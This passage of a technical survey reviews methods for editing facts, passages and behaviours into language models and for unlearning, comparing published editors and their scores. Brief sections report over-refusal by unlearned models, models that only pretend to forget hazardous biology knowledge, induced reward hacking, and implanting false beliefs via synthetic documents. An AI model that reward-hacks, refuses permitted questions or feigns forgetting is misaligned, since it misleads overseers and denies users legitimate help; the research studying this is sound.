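The comparison with AlphaEdit cannot show which part of SDF was responsible, because the two methods differ in both how they change the weights and what they train on. Slocum and colleagues ran a more informative ablation, in which they kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different prompts had produced them. At the low end, the training set consisted of paraphrases of the universe context. Greater variety barely affected answers to direct questions but led to much better results on indirect ones. A model can thus learn to state a fact from rewordings alone, but it applies the fact more widely if the documents use it in many contexts.

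SDF was least reliable for claims that contradict basic knowledge. After training on documents about a world in which gravity follows an inverse cube law, a model used that law in physics problems. But when the researchers asked it to criticise a text with the same claim, it identified the claim as false. Classifiers trained on internal activations to separate true from false statements usually classified the implanted facts as true. But a stricter version, also trained on other implanted facts, identified most of the false ones and missed only the most plausible.

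The universe context specifies some details that a one-sentence request leaves out, such as whether the inverse cube law would change the length of the year. The documents still contain many details that the requester didn't choose, because the writing model has to invent people, institutions and studies.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) avoids generating a new collection of documents for every fact. It trained a model on documents for many facts, with the relevant fact in the prompt each time. This model accepted facts given in the prompt more readily than an ordinary model did, but it was more likely to drop them after several rounds of objections than models trained with SDF on a single fact.

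Documents can also describe behaviour. Anthropic reports using SDF on documents in line with Claude's constitution, its statement of how the model should behave, together with example responses and reinforcement learning. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on texts that discuss Claude's tendency to exploit flaws in a reward but contain no examples of it. This training could make the behaviour more or less frequent. They describe the work as preliminary, but it suggests that an edit can change behaviour without examples of the desired output.

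### A reward for good answers

Reinforcement learning trains a model on text the model itself writes. A reward function scores each answer, and training makes higher-scoring answers more probable. In principle, every good answer can receive a high reward, however the model words it. *EtCon* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning as the second of two stages.

The first stage resembles ordinary fine-tuning. The model writes a chain of thought, a step-by-step explanation that leads to the new answer, and the training data combines this text with the exact target at the end. Training changes one matrix in each of five feed-forward layers. The loss stops rewarding increases in a token's probability once it reaches 1.6 times its value before the edit, for example 0.16 for a token that started at 0.10. This limit protects the rest of the model. After this stage alone, Llama-3-8B-Instruct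 gave the new answer in only 3.3% of cases on CounterFact.

In the second stage, the model generates eight complete answers to each question in the edit requests. Each answer receives

reward = 0.7 × accuracy + 0.05 × format + 0.15 × cleanliness + 0.1 × consistency

where every component is 0 or 1. Cleanliness means that there is no extraneous text, and consistency that the reasoning agrees with the final answer. Training then compares each answer with the average of its group. Suppose three of the eight are right and earn 1.0, while the other five fail only on accuracy and earn 0.3. The average is 0.5625, so training pushes the right answers up with a weight of 0.4375 and the wrong ones down with a weight of 0.2625. If all eight earn 0.3, the weights are zero and the reward teaches the model nothing. This may explain why the second stage hardly helped on a model without any earlier edit,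 which rarely produces the new answer by chance.

The accuracy component rewards a response only if its extracted final answer exactly matches the target string after normalisation. "Andrew Burnham" would fail if the target is "Andy Burnham". EtCon thus leaves the model free to word its explanation, but the answer itself still has only one correct form. Li and colleagues do count equivalent wordings as correct when they use GPT-4.1 to evaluate the edited models, but not during training.

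For the evaluation, the models generated answers freely until they stopped. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 1,000 successive edits from zsRE:

| Method | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.8% | 2.4% | 38.6% |
| No edit + second stage | 5.2% | 4.7% | 38.4% |
| FT-M | 16.6% | 15.5% | 29.3% |
| FT-M + second stage | 62.9% | 52.7% | 24.9% |
| AlphaEdit | 18.7% | 14.0% | 6.3% |
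| AlphaEdit + second stage | 50.4% | 38.7% | 5.4% |
| EtCon | 73.5% | 63.1% | 30.2% |

Most of the improvement in reliability comes from the second stage, which also works after other editors. The first stage matters more for preserving what the model could already do. EtCon's locality is higher than that of the other edited models, but still well below the unedited model's 38.6%. Locality here seems to be the share of unrelated questions that a model answers correctly, because the unedited model would score 100% if it measured agreement with its own earlier answers. In a different test, on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AlphaEdit damaged the model too badly for the second stage to repair.

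EtCon's lead over the unmodified editors also reflects extra training. Its second stage runs for 100 steps on eight H800 GPUs. Li and colleagues report that 15 steps take about an hour, so the full stage would take almost seven hours. The other editors in the main comparison had no such stage. On CounterFact with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AlphaEdit alone reached 61.0% reliability, not far below EtCon's 67.1%.

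A reward can also favour unwanted answers. One requested edit was to change the football coach Fernando Santos's citizenship to the United States. When Li and colleagues removed the cleanliness component from the reward, the model gave both "United States of America" and "Portugal" as its final answer. Generality on CounterFact fell from 53.4% to 22.4%. Without the consistency component, the model's reasoning concluded with Portugal, but it answered the United States and then immediately corrected that to Portugal. Reliability fell from 67.1% to 51.6%.

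The reward also doesn't specify what else should follow from the new fact. EtCon correctly answered 24.2% of questions that combine an edited fact with one further step, which was better than the other editors tested but far below its results on direct questions. Li and colleagues suggest adding a reward for such questions, but this would again require someone to specify the correct answers.

### Who decides which outputs are correct?

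| Method | What the user supplies | Standard during training |
|---|---|---|
| SERAC on ConvSent | a topic and a sentiment | BlenderBot's responses, labelled by a sentiment classifier |
| Distillation | a definition or other information | the predictions of a copy that has the information in its prompt |
| SDF | a description of a world | documents that another model wrote from the description |
| EtCon | a question and an answer | a string match on the final answer, plus three rules about the text |

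SERAC's developers decide what counts as a correct answer before any user requests an edit. If their data labels a lukewarm remark as negative, the same standard applies to every later request for a negative opinion, and changing it means retraining the counterfactual model. In distillation, the standard is how the model being edited answers when the information is in its prompt. The user can sample some of these answers before the edit and reword the information if they are poor.

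With SDF, the user writes or approves the universe context, but another model generates the rest of the documents' content. Somebody could read a sample of the documents before training, but hardly all 40,000. EtCon's standard is the easiest to state and check because it consists of explicit rules, but as the Santos example shows, it is hard to foresee every bad answer that satisfies them.

Suppose a request states only that Andy Burnham is prime minister, and a user asks the edited model who lives at 10 Downing Street. SERAC's scope classifier may or may not match the question to the request. Distillation teaches the model the connection if one of the prompted copy's continuations includes it, and SDF does so if enough documents mention Burnham moving there. EtCon's reward doesn't cover the question unless someone adds it to the requests.

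## How is a whole passage edited into a model?

Some updates are too long to fit in a name or short phrase. A user may want a model to answer "What did Andy Burnham do before he became prime minister?" with a full paragraph, solve an exercise with a particular derivation, or write a particular Python function. The edit request then pairs a question with a passage that can be hundreds of tokens long. Researchers call this unstructured knowledge editing because the new knowledge isn't given as a subject, relation and object, such as (United Kingdom, prime minister, Andy Burnham).

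Most editors for this task again target one exact string, as MEND does, but a much longer one. Their developers mainly check how closely the edited model reproduces the passage, but people who request such an edit usually also want the model to use the information when answering other questions.

### Why one vector struggles with a passage

ROME and MEMIT make each edit through a single vector z, which acts at the last token of the subject. This vector has to determine a few tokens when the new answer is a name like "Andy Burnham", but a hundred or more when it is a paragraph. The model can use z for later tokens only through attention, which carries information from earlier positions to later ones.

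This influence fades quickly. Tian, He and colleagues (*AnyEdit++*, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a sample text and found that a prediction's sensitivity to a hidden state (the vector that represents a token inside the model) fell sharply with the distance between them. A single z can therefore control the first words of a passage much better than the last ones.

The position of the edit matters too. A language model processes text from left to right, so its hidden state at "Burnham" is the same in "What did Andy Burnham study?" and "What did Andy Burnham do before he became prime minister?" Deng, Wei and colleagues (2024) point out in *Everything is Editable* that a vector at the subject contains no information about the words that follow. In a passage, it may also be unclear which word is the subject.

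Moving the edit to the end of the question doesn't solve this. When Deng and colleagues tried this on the dataset KEBench, ROME's accuracy fell from 77.9% to 44.1% on the original questions and from 68.4% to 23.6% on paraphrases. MEMIT's accuracy fell from 74.8% to 37.6% and from 64.3% to 27.1%, respectively.

### UnKE: a larger edit at the last token

UnKE, the editor that Deng and colleagues propose, nevertheless acts on the last token of the question, because only this position can take in the whole question. To compensate, it changes a larger part of the model, in two steps:

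1. It searches for a vector z that makes the whole target passage as probable as possible when added to the hidden state of the last question token after layer 7. The adjusted state is k*.
2. It trains layer 7, including its attention part, to produce k* whenever the model reads the question.

The loss in the second step is a sum of squared distances:

‖h_n − k\*‖² + Σ_{i<n} ‖h_i − h_i,old‖² + Σ_s ‖h_s − h_s,old‖²

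Here h_i is the output of the edited layer at question token i, and n is the last question token. The second term keeps the layer's outputs at the earlier question tokens as they were, and the third does the same for every token s in a random sample of pretraining text. The layers above layer 7 don't change, so they should turn k\* into the passage as they did during the search.

Deng and colleagues justify the larger edit with an experiment in which MEMIT worked about equally well at different depths of the model. They conclude that knowledge is spread across layers. The experiment is limited evidence for this, because an edit can succeed at a layer where the model did not store the fact. UnKE still has to fit the entire passage into one vector.

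The paper's test set, UnKEBench, has been more influential than the editor. *ManiEdit* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as 1,000 texts that contradict what models have learned. Each text comes with a question, a paraphrase of it, a long reference answer and several questions about details.

### AnyEdit: a vector for each chunk

AnyEdit, published in 2025, divides the target passage Y into chunks C₁ to C_M and finds a separate vector for each. In the configuration Liu and colleagues tested, chunks were 40 or 50 tokens long, depending on the model. The first vector acts at the end of the question, and each later vector acts at the last token of the preceding chunk, called the anchor.

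For chunk j, AnyEdit searches for

z_j = argmax_z log p(C_j | q, C₁, …, C_j−1; z₁, …, z_j−1, z)

where q is the question. The vectors for the earlier chunks remain active during the search, and the new one acts at the anchor of chunk j. The justification is that a text's probability is a product over its tokens, so the log probability of the passage is the sum of those of its chunks. An editor can therefore work on one term at a time. A 120-token answer in chunks of 40 tokens gets three vectors, and none of them has to reach further than 40 tokens.

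Each search produces a pair (k_j, v_j), where k_j is the input to the feed-forward matrix W at the anchor and v_j is the output the matrix should give. AnyEdit then writes all the pairs into the weights at once, usually with MEMIT's least-squares procedure, which brings Wk_j close to v_j while limiting the change on ordinary text.

This design relies on the exact wording of the passage. Suppose the first chunk ends with "took office on 20 July 2026" and the second explains that Burnham had been mayor of Greater Manchester. AnyEdit computes the second anchor's input after the model has read the first chunk word for word. If the edited model phrases the first chunk differently, the input changes and the second vector may have less effect. A direct question about Burnham's previous office may never produce a similar input, and the objective doesn't train the model to answer it.

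### AnyEdit++: chunks that begin at surprising words

Fixed chunks can separate words that belong together. In one mathematical text, AnyEdit's boundary fell between "6 is the product of" and "2 and 3". AnyEdit++, which Tian and colleagues presented in June 2026, instead calculates the surprisal of each token,

S(y_t) = −log p(y_t | y₁, …, y_t−1)

and starts new chunks at the tokens with the highest values. A word to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 has a surprisal of 0.11, while one with a probability of 0.02 has a surprisal of 3.91. The rest of the procedure is the same as in AnyEdit.

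The paper introduces surprisal as an approximation of Bayesian surprise. Bayesian surprise is the KL divergence between the model's predictions after and before it reads a token. Surprisal and Bayesian surprise can differ greatly. For example, "Keir" may be fully expected, with a surprisal near zero, and still change the prediction for the next token completely, to "Starmer". High surprisal also doesn't guarantee a sentence boundary, because the most surprising word may be a name or number in the middle of a sentence.

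Tian and colleagues give two theoretical reasons for their boundaries. The first concerns interference between the vectors when MEMIT writes them into one matrix. For chunk j, the error that the other chunks cause is at most

Σ_{t≠j} ‖z_t‖ × |k_tᵀ A k_j|

where A is a matrix that depends on ordinary text. If two anchors have similar inputs, an update for one also changes the output at the other. Chunks from AnyEdit++ were less alike than fixed ones, with an average cosine similarity of 0.51 instead of 0.59 between text embeddings, and the anchor inputs were less alike too.

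The second reason is that a vector most strongly affects the token immediately after it. This is also true of AnyEdit's anchors, but AnyEdit++ places its vectors immediately before the words that are hardest for the model to predict.

The main tests use EditEverything, a collection of passages from mathematics, code, physics, chemistry, biology, news and poetry. The results below are average BLEU scores. BLEU measures overlap in short word sequences, and an identical text scores 100.

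| Editor | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 42.6 | 58.5 | 26.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 40.4 | 62.4 | 26.0 |
| AnyEdit | 72.6 | 81.8 | 42.3 |
| AnyEdit++ | 75.0 | 85.3 | 50.1 |
| FT-UKE | 99.9 | 99.5 | – |

Dividing the passage helps far more than choosing better boundaries. On UnKEBench with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MEMIT, which does not divide the passage, scored 24.8. AnyEdit, which does, scored 79.0, and AnyEdit++, which chooses better boundaries, scored 81.6. The new boundaries helped most on code with Llama-2-7B, where they raised the score from 50.8 to 70.5. Tian and colleagues also found that AnyEdit++ had an advantage on long mathematical solutions, regardless of their length.

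The last row of the table, FT-UKE, comes from a separate experiment in the same paper. FT-UKE is ordinary fine-tuning with carefully chosen settings, and it reproduces the passages almost perfectly. Tian and colleagues included it to show that their chunking could improve it further, from 99.90 to 99.95 on the newer Llama model. *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (Xiong, Tan and Chen, 2025), which introduced FT-UKE, attributes the poor results of earlier fine-tuning to four factors in how researchers had applied it. When Xiong and colleagues edited many passages together, FT-UKE's average lead over the best specialised editors grew from 6.78% to 10.80% as the batches became larger. There is therefore little reason to prefer AnyEdit or AnyEdit++ for reproducing a passage. To be preferable, they would have to cause fewer side effects or teach the model to use the passage better. Xiong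 and colleagues note that earlier tests of passage editing didn't check locality, and they built two datasets to do so.

A high BLEU score is also weak evidence that a derivation or program works. If an edited model writes 34/3 instead of 34/2 in a long solution, the text still overlaps almost completely with the reference, but the result is wrong. A correct program that uses a different algorithm from the reference gets a low score. The comparison in *AnyEdit++* measures how similar the generated code is to the reference code, without running the generated code.

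### ManiEdit: hundreds of passages in sequence

A model in use would need new edits over time, and each new edit can damage earlier ones. ManiEdit, from September 2026, searches for one vector per chunk, as AnyEdit does, but changes where the chunks begin and how the vectors are written into the weights.

It chooses anchors by their leverage, kᵀΣ⁻¹k, where k is again the input to the feed-forward matrix and Σ is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text. Leverage is high if k points in a direction that is rare in ordinary text. In a two-dimensional example, suppose Σ is diagonal with entries 4 and 1. The inputs (2, 0) and (0, 2) have the same length, but their leverages are 1 and 4. Liu and colleagues prove that, for a given change in output, the smallest possible disturbance to ordinary text is inversely proportional to leverage, so the minimum for an edit at (0, 2) is a quarter of that at (2,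 0).

To add the passage with anchor inputs K and desired outputs V, ManiEdit then looks for the weight change Δ that minimises

‖(W + ΔP)K − V‖² + λ‖ΔΣ^½‖²

The second term penalises changes that would affect ordinary text. The matrix P removes the directions that earlier edits used, so PK_i is approximately zero for the inputs K_i of every earlier edit. ManiEdit adds Δ to the weights, not ΔP, so the protection is incomplete. In a measurement over 500 edits, the typical effect of a new update on all the earlier inputs together was about 0.3 times its effect on its own inputs. Without P, it was 9 times as large.

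Liu and colleagues made 500 edits, one passage at a time, and then generated the models' answers with greedy decoding. This table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on UnKEBench, scored from 0 to 100 by ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap. MOSE is an editor for long sequences of edits that multiplies the weights by a matrix instead of adding to them.

| Editor | Original question | Paraphrase | Questions about details |
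|---|---|---|---|
| UnKE | 8.1 | 10.6 | 6.4 |
| AnyEdit | 15.9 | 15.5 | 15.3 |
| AnyEdit++ | 13.2 | 13.2 | – |
| FT-UKE | 21.3 | 20.4 | – |
| MOSE | 31.7 | 30.9 | 27.4 |
| GRACE | 37.1 | 28.0 | 24.6 |
| ManiEdit | 39.4 | 38.1 | 32.0 |

FT-UKE no longer recited the passages near-perfectly in this test. After 100 edits with AnyEdit, the model's accuracy was close to zero on tests of sentiment, grammar and paraphrase recognition. After all 500 edits with ManiEdit, the model stayed within about two percentage points of its original accuracy on these three tests, although its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 70.4% to 64.9%. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, 500 further edits lowered ManiEdit's ROUGE-L on the original questions from 37.3 to 35.0 and MOSE's from 31.8 to 20.6.

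Even ManiEdit's ROUGE-L score of 39.4 is far below what a faithful copy of the passage would get. ROUGE-L measures overlap in wording, so the score could be low because the model left out content or because it gave a good answer in other words.

### Reciting a passage and using it

The clearest evidence that a model can reproduce a passage without being able to use it comes from GRACE, which applies its stored vectors only to inputs similar to the edited ones. On UnKEBench, GRACE almost matched ManiEdit on the original questions, but its score fell by nine points when the questions were reworded.

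The difference was larger on 354 passages from AKEW, a benchmark that presents updates as free text. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRACE scored 48.3 on the original questions and ManiEdit scored 38.0, but on paraphrases GRACE fell to 20.7 and ManiEdit to 35.1. Testing only the original questions would have favoured GRACE.

Scores on details are harder to interpret, because the reference answers are shorter and Liu and colleagues give no results for the unedited model. MELO, which stores edits in small add-on modules, and GRACE provide an indirect estimate, because both use the original model when a question matches no stored edit. On the AKEW passages, they scored 41.6 and 41.7 on details with Qwen and 40.0 each with Llama3-8B-Instruct. This close agreement suggests that the unedited models would score roughly the same. ManiEdit's 44.7 with Qwen would then be a gain of only about three points,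 and its 32.7 with Llama a loss of about seven. On UnKEBench, the same comparison gives ManiEdit a gain of about eight points with Qwen and ten with Llama, so its edits seem to help with details there.

ManiEdit can also do poorly on paraphrased questions. On another part of AKEW, paraphrasing the question lowered its BERTScore, which compares texts by meaning, from 73.9 to 50.8 with Qwen.

In *EvoEdit*, Cao, Ji and colleagues (2025) built MRLF-Bench, a benchmark that tests four levels of understanding. (Liu and colleagues' comparison includes a different editor, also named EvoEdit.) MRLF-Bench contains 16,835 counterfactual texts of about 142 words each, with two questions per text at every level. At the lowest level, the model fills a gap in the original text. The second level rewords a question about the text, the third adds a condition such as a date, and the highest requires an inference,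 such as calculating from two dates how long someone held a job.

Cao and colleagues' editor fine-tunes the model on the text itself. It adds random noise to the vectors that represent the input tokens, so that the model depends less on exact wording. To limit forgetting, it then averages the most important weight matrices with their versions from the original model and the previous edit. These are the BLEU scores for LLaMA-3 at the last editing step:

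| Question | Unedited | Fine-tuning | EvoEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill a gap | 61.9 | 85.9 | 86.5 |
| Reworded | 26.3 | 50.2 | 56.1 |
| With a condition | 33.6 | 54.9 | 60.6 |
| Requires inference | 28.4 | 50.9 | 56.4 |

The edited model is much better at recitation than at anything else, but so was the model before editing, and EvoEdit raised its scores by 25 to 30 points at every level. With LLaMA-2, the gain was 43 points for gap-filling questions and 31 to 33 for the others, which suggests some advantage for recitation.

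The unedited LLaMA-3 had never seen the invented facts, so its score of 61.9 must come from good guesses or partial matches. BLEU also gives credit for "He worked there for three years" when the right answer is "He worked there for two years". The similar gains at all levels are encouraging, but they don't show how many inferences the edited model got right.

EvoEdit was weaker at retaining earlier edits, scoring between 37 and 42 on questions about them after 2,500 edits. Cao and colleagues don't name the model they tested, but if it was LLaMA-3, which averaged 37.5 on the benchmark before any editing, little of the knowledge from earlier edits remained. Their ablation study reports scores of about 88 for EvoEdit, far above its averages in the main results, so the two sets of figures may not be comparable.

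Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, tested edits of medical knowledge by accuracy, which gives no partial credit. They selected exam questions that each model answered wrongly before the edit, and wrote new clinical scenarios that required the same knowledge, all of which the models had also got wrong. On one of the two datasets, with the short correct answer as the target, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct edited with AnyEdit got 36.6% of the edited questions and 25.5% of the new scenarios right. With AlphaEdit, it got 43.9% and 31.2%.

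Even these modest figures may overstate how well the models applied the new knowledge. The original questions in that dataset have four options, and if the scenarios keep this format, a model that started guessing would get 25% right. On the other dataset, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AnyEdit did better on new scenarios (52.2%) than on the edited questions (39.1%), so at least some of its correct answers on the scenarios probably didn't come from the edit.

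Chen and colleagues then compared three targets: the short answer, a reference passage such as a textbook explanation, and a rationale that the model had written itself from the reference. The rationale worked best, improving performance over the short answer by an average of 7.7% on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 11.3% on a smaller one and 6.3% on Qwen. With MEMIT as the editor, models edited with rationales also explained their answers better than models edited with reference passages. So the choice of passage matters, as well as how accurately the model learns it. The comparison doesn't show why the rationale worked better than the reference, because the two differ in two ways: the model wrote the rationale, and the rationale leads explicitly to the answer.

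## What should a model say after unlearning?

An edit request at least describes the desired output, but an unlearning request usually contains only the material to remove. If a woman asks a company to remove her address from its model, she doesn't normally write the reply that the model should give the next person who asks for it. The developer of the unlearning method has to choose a reply or accept whatever the training produces.

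### Removal and suppression

The formal answer is that the unlearned model should behave like the retrained reference model:

p_unlearned(y | x) ≈ p_retrained(y | x) for every input x and output y

In principle, the reference model fully specifies what a model should say after unlearning, because it gives a probability for every possible reply. But developers can rarely train the reference model, which they would have to do to get these probabilities, and its replies may be ones that nobody wants.

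TOFU, a benchmark about fictitious authors, includes Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, who writes French literature. In *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint* (2025), Liu, Lou and colleagues report that a model that had not yet learned about him gave his genre as "Alternate History". A model that lacks information may thus guess instead of declining to answer. Many unlearning methods try to approximate behaviour that Yuan and colleagues call unpredictable in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024). They warn that this behaviour may include such hallucinations (fluent statements with no basis in fact), and recommend that an unlearned model avoid the content or show that it doesn't know it.

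The reference model can also give the right answer. If the forget set contains the sentence "X is born in Y" and the retain set contains "The birthplace of X is Y", a model trained on the retain set alone will still learn where X was born. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes cases in which the retain set doesn't contain the fact. A model may produce a particular phone number after its developers have deleted every text with that number, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. If a user's prompt includes someone's address and demographic details, the model might also infer the person's health status from what it learned about similar people.

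Bogen and colleagues therefore distinguish two goals. Removal eliminates the influence of certain training data on the model. Suppression keeps certain content out of the output. If F is the set of forbidden outputs, suppression requires only that

P(y is in F | x) ≤ ε

for some small ε. This leaves open what the model should output instead. An output filter, which checks the text before the user sees it, can achieve suppression without changing the model at all.

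A model can meet either requirement without meeting the other. Suppose the forget set consists of all reports that Andy Burnham became prime minister, and the reference model answers "Keir Starmer" 90% of the time and guesses "Andy Burnham" 4% of the time. An unlearned model that always declines to name the prime minister suppresses the fact perfectly but behaves very differently from the reference model. A model that copies the reference model exactly still names Burnham 4% of the time.

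The reason for the request determines which requirement matters. Bogen and colleagues point out that suppression would probably not satisfy a law that explicitly required developers to remove data from the training set. Even after retraining, a model's outputs might still resemble a copyright holder's work. It may also be unclear what to delete. Leaving out every picture of Spiderman might still leave photographs of people in Spiderman costumes, while leaving out everything about spiders and comic books would remove far too much.

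Yuan and colleagues divide unlearning methods into untargeted and targeted. Untargeted methods move the model away from the old answer without specifying a new one, in the hope that the result resembles the reference model. Targeted methods train the model to give a specified kind of response, such as a refusal.

### Gradient ascent: away from the old answer

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training. For each forgotten answer y to a question x, it minimises

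log p(y | x)

This loss has no lowest value. It falls by 2.3 when the probability of y drops from 0.1 to 0.01, and by the same amount when the probability drops from one in a million to one in ten million, a change no user would notice.

Gradient ascent also pushes hardest on tokens that the model would hardly ever produce anyway. A language model computes a score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities. If the forgotten token has probability p, the gradient of log p with respect to that token's own score is 1 − p, which is 0.1 at p = 0.9 and 0.999 at p = 0.001.

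In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied gradient ascent to Llama 3.2 1B, with a tenth of TOFU as the forget set. Before unlearning, the model correctly answered that Takashi Nakamura's father was a mechanic and his mother a florist. Afterwards, it answered the same question by repeating only the word "always". All three standard scores that Li and colleagues calculated were 0.00, the best possible result. The output counts as a success under the definition of suppression because it mentions neither a mechanic nor a florist.

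A common variant, gradient difference, adds ordinary training on the retain set. Li and colleagues report that the ascent term still tends to dominate. The added term covers only retained questions, so it doesn't specify how the model should answer the forgotten ones.

### NPO: a push that fades

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) limits how far the training goes. It comes from direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers and makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable, relative to the original model. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) treats the forgotten answer as the rejected one and drops the preferred answer from the formula. For a single example, the loss is

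(2/b) × log(1 + r^b), with r = p(y | x) / p_original(y | x)

Here r is the ratio of the answer's current probability to its original one, and b is a positive setting. Differentiating gives the gradient of log p, as in gradient ascent, multiplied by the weight

2r^b / (1 + r^b)

The weight starts at 1, because r is 1 before any training, and falls as the answer becomes less probable:

| r | Weight at b = 1 | Weight at b = 0.1 |
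|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.57 |

Once the answer is a hundred times less probable than before, the push has almost disappeared at b = 1, but more than three quarters of it remains at b = 0.1. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), which used b = 0.9, notes that the method turns into gradient ascent as b approaches zero. The loss has a lower bound for any positive b, and *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) attributes the method's greater stability to this bound.

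The ratio r covers the whole answer, so in a long answer it can become very small even when each token's probability falls only slightly. If each of 20 tokens keeps 80% of its original probability under teacher forcing, r is 0.8²⁰, or about 0.01. At b = 1, training on this answer then practically stops.

NPO also doesn't specify which answers should gain the probability that the original answer loses. Li and colleagues asked a model unlearned with NPO what language Hsiao Yun-Hwa, another TOFU author, typically writes in. The original answer was that she "typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience". Unlearning had reduced the probability of that string to 0.06, but the model still disclosed the fact by answering "She mainly writes in English."

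Li and colleagues attribute this to what they call the squeezing effect. Probabilities must add up to one, so when one string loses probability, others gain it. The gains tend to go to strings that were already probable, and many of those are rewordings of the forgotten answer. In the invented table near the start of this report, "Andy Burnham" had a probability of 0.25, other correct wordings 0.35, "Keir Starmer" 0.30 and everything else 0.10. If unlearning reduces "Andy Burnham" to zero and the rest grow in proportion, the other correct wordings rise to 0.47 and "Keir Starmer" to 0.40, so a user will still learn Burnham's name almost half of the time.

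The proposed remedy also suppresses the model's own most confident outputs. One version lowers the probability of the tokens that the model currently ranks highest at each position. Another samples complete answers from the model and adds them to the forget set. Either version should suppress many rewordings of the unwanted answer, but neither specifies what the model should say instead.

More recently, *TULIP* (September 2026) found the same problem. Models unlearned with gradient difference, NPO or a related method sometimes changed only the format of an answer and kept the information. The paper's explanation is that these methods suppress the tokens of the original answer, but a model that starts with a different word can still go on to state the old fact.

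### A flat distribution

An untargeted method can also train the model to be uncertain. Yuan and colleagues propose maximising the entropy of each next-token prediction on the forget set. Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability and is highest when all tokens are equally probable.

*Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) points out that suppressing the correct token doesn't necessarily make a model less certain. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, which gives an entropy of 0.61 nats. If unlearning eliminates the first token and the other two grow in proportion, their probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25, and the entropy falls to 0.56. The model is now more certain than before, but about a different token. A uniform distribution over the three tokens would have an entropy of 1.10.

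A uniform distribution over the full vocabulary is a precise target, but a model that matched it would generate random tokens. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* flattens the distribution over only the highest-ranked tokens, mainly to reduce computation. This should also make nonsense less likely, because the top candidates often fit the sentence. However, if the top candidates for a birthplace are five cities, the model will still name one of them.

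### A refusal

The simplest targeted method replaces every forgotten answer with "I don't know" and fine-tunes the model on the result, together with ordinary training on the retain set:

−log p("I don't know" | forgotten question) − log p(answer | retained question)

As in MEND, the target is an exact string, but many questions now share it. Some methods vary the refusal. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) draws it at random from a pool of 100 templates so that the model doesn't overfit to one phrase. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) has a language model write a separate refusal for each question, with a logical explanation and a constructive alternative. It argues that a target must specify both which questions the unlearning covers and how the model should respond to them.

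A model that refuses questions about forgotten information may also refuse questions it should still answer, because a question about a forgotten author looks very much like one about a retained author. A model can score well on the forget set by refusing both. *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues, 2024) provides indirect evidence of such over-refusal. Its prompts name the information to forget, and the model should output only the word "forgot" if a question concerns that information, but answer normally otherwise. Given five examples in the prompt, Llama-2-7B correctly output "forgot" for 95.7% of the affected questions about world facts, but correctly answered only 6.8% of the others. With a different kind of prompt, it correctly answered 43.6% of the others, so many of the failures were probably needless refusals.

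Takashiro and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on both kinds of question. It still output "forgot" for 92.3% of the affected questions, and its accuracy on the others rose to 42.7%. Training on enough retained questions can therefore limit over-refusal, at least when the prompt states what to forget.

A refusal also doesn't show that the model has lost the information. Takashiro and colleagues found that the middle layers of their fine-tuned models still produced the right answer, and that the models switched to "forgot" only at the last layer. They describe this as pretending to forget. That may be good enough if the aim is to suppress the information rather than remove it.

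Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, found something similar with hazardous biological knowledge. A model fine-tuned to answer "I don't know" refused many open questions, but still did well on multiple-choice questions about the same knowledge. They also checked whether refusals survived a simple follow-up question, using a model already unlearned with RMU, a method that pushes the model's internal activations on forgotten text towards a random direction. After additional training on "I don't know", this model refused 63.4% of the questions at first, but only 26.2% both at first and after the follow-up.

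ReVa specifies the refusal as an internal state instead of a string. It takes 20 prompts that the RMU model refused and extracts a direction r from the model's activations on them. Training then minimises the squared distance between the activations on forgotten text and a multiple of r, which lets the model word the refusal itself. The trained model refused 60.9% of the questions the first time and 45.4% both times, so about three quarters of its initial refusals persisted the second time, compared with about two fifths after training on the refusal string.

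An unlearned model can choose "I don't know" for reasons unrelated to its meaning. When Gu and colleagues added it as option E to multiple-choice questions, models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO chose it very often. But they chose option E about as often when it read "I like the weather in California." When the options were in random order, the NPO model chose "I don't know" 19% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

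### A generic replacement

In *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), Eldan and Russinovich wanted a model to continue text about Harry Potter as if he were an ordinary, unknown character. Their method builds the target from the model's own predictions:

1. They compiled a dictionary of about 1,500 terms specific to the books, each with a generic counterpart. "Harry", for instance, became "Jon".
2. They replaced these terms throughout the text they wanted the model to forget.
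3. They ran the original model on the altered text and recorded its next-token predictions.
4. They fine-tuned the model to make the same predictions on the unaltered text.

A model that knows the Harry Potter books will give a high probability to "magic" after "Harry Potter studies". If the name is "Jon" with an ordinary surname, it will give higher probabilities to subjects such as law or medicine. After fine-tuning, it should do the same for Harry Potter.

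This resembles the distillation method described earlier, in which the teacher was a copy of the model with extra information in its prompt. Here the teacher is the same model with some information removed. The target is again a probability distribution over many possible continuations, so the model can still produce varied text.

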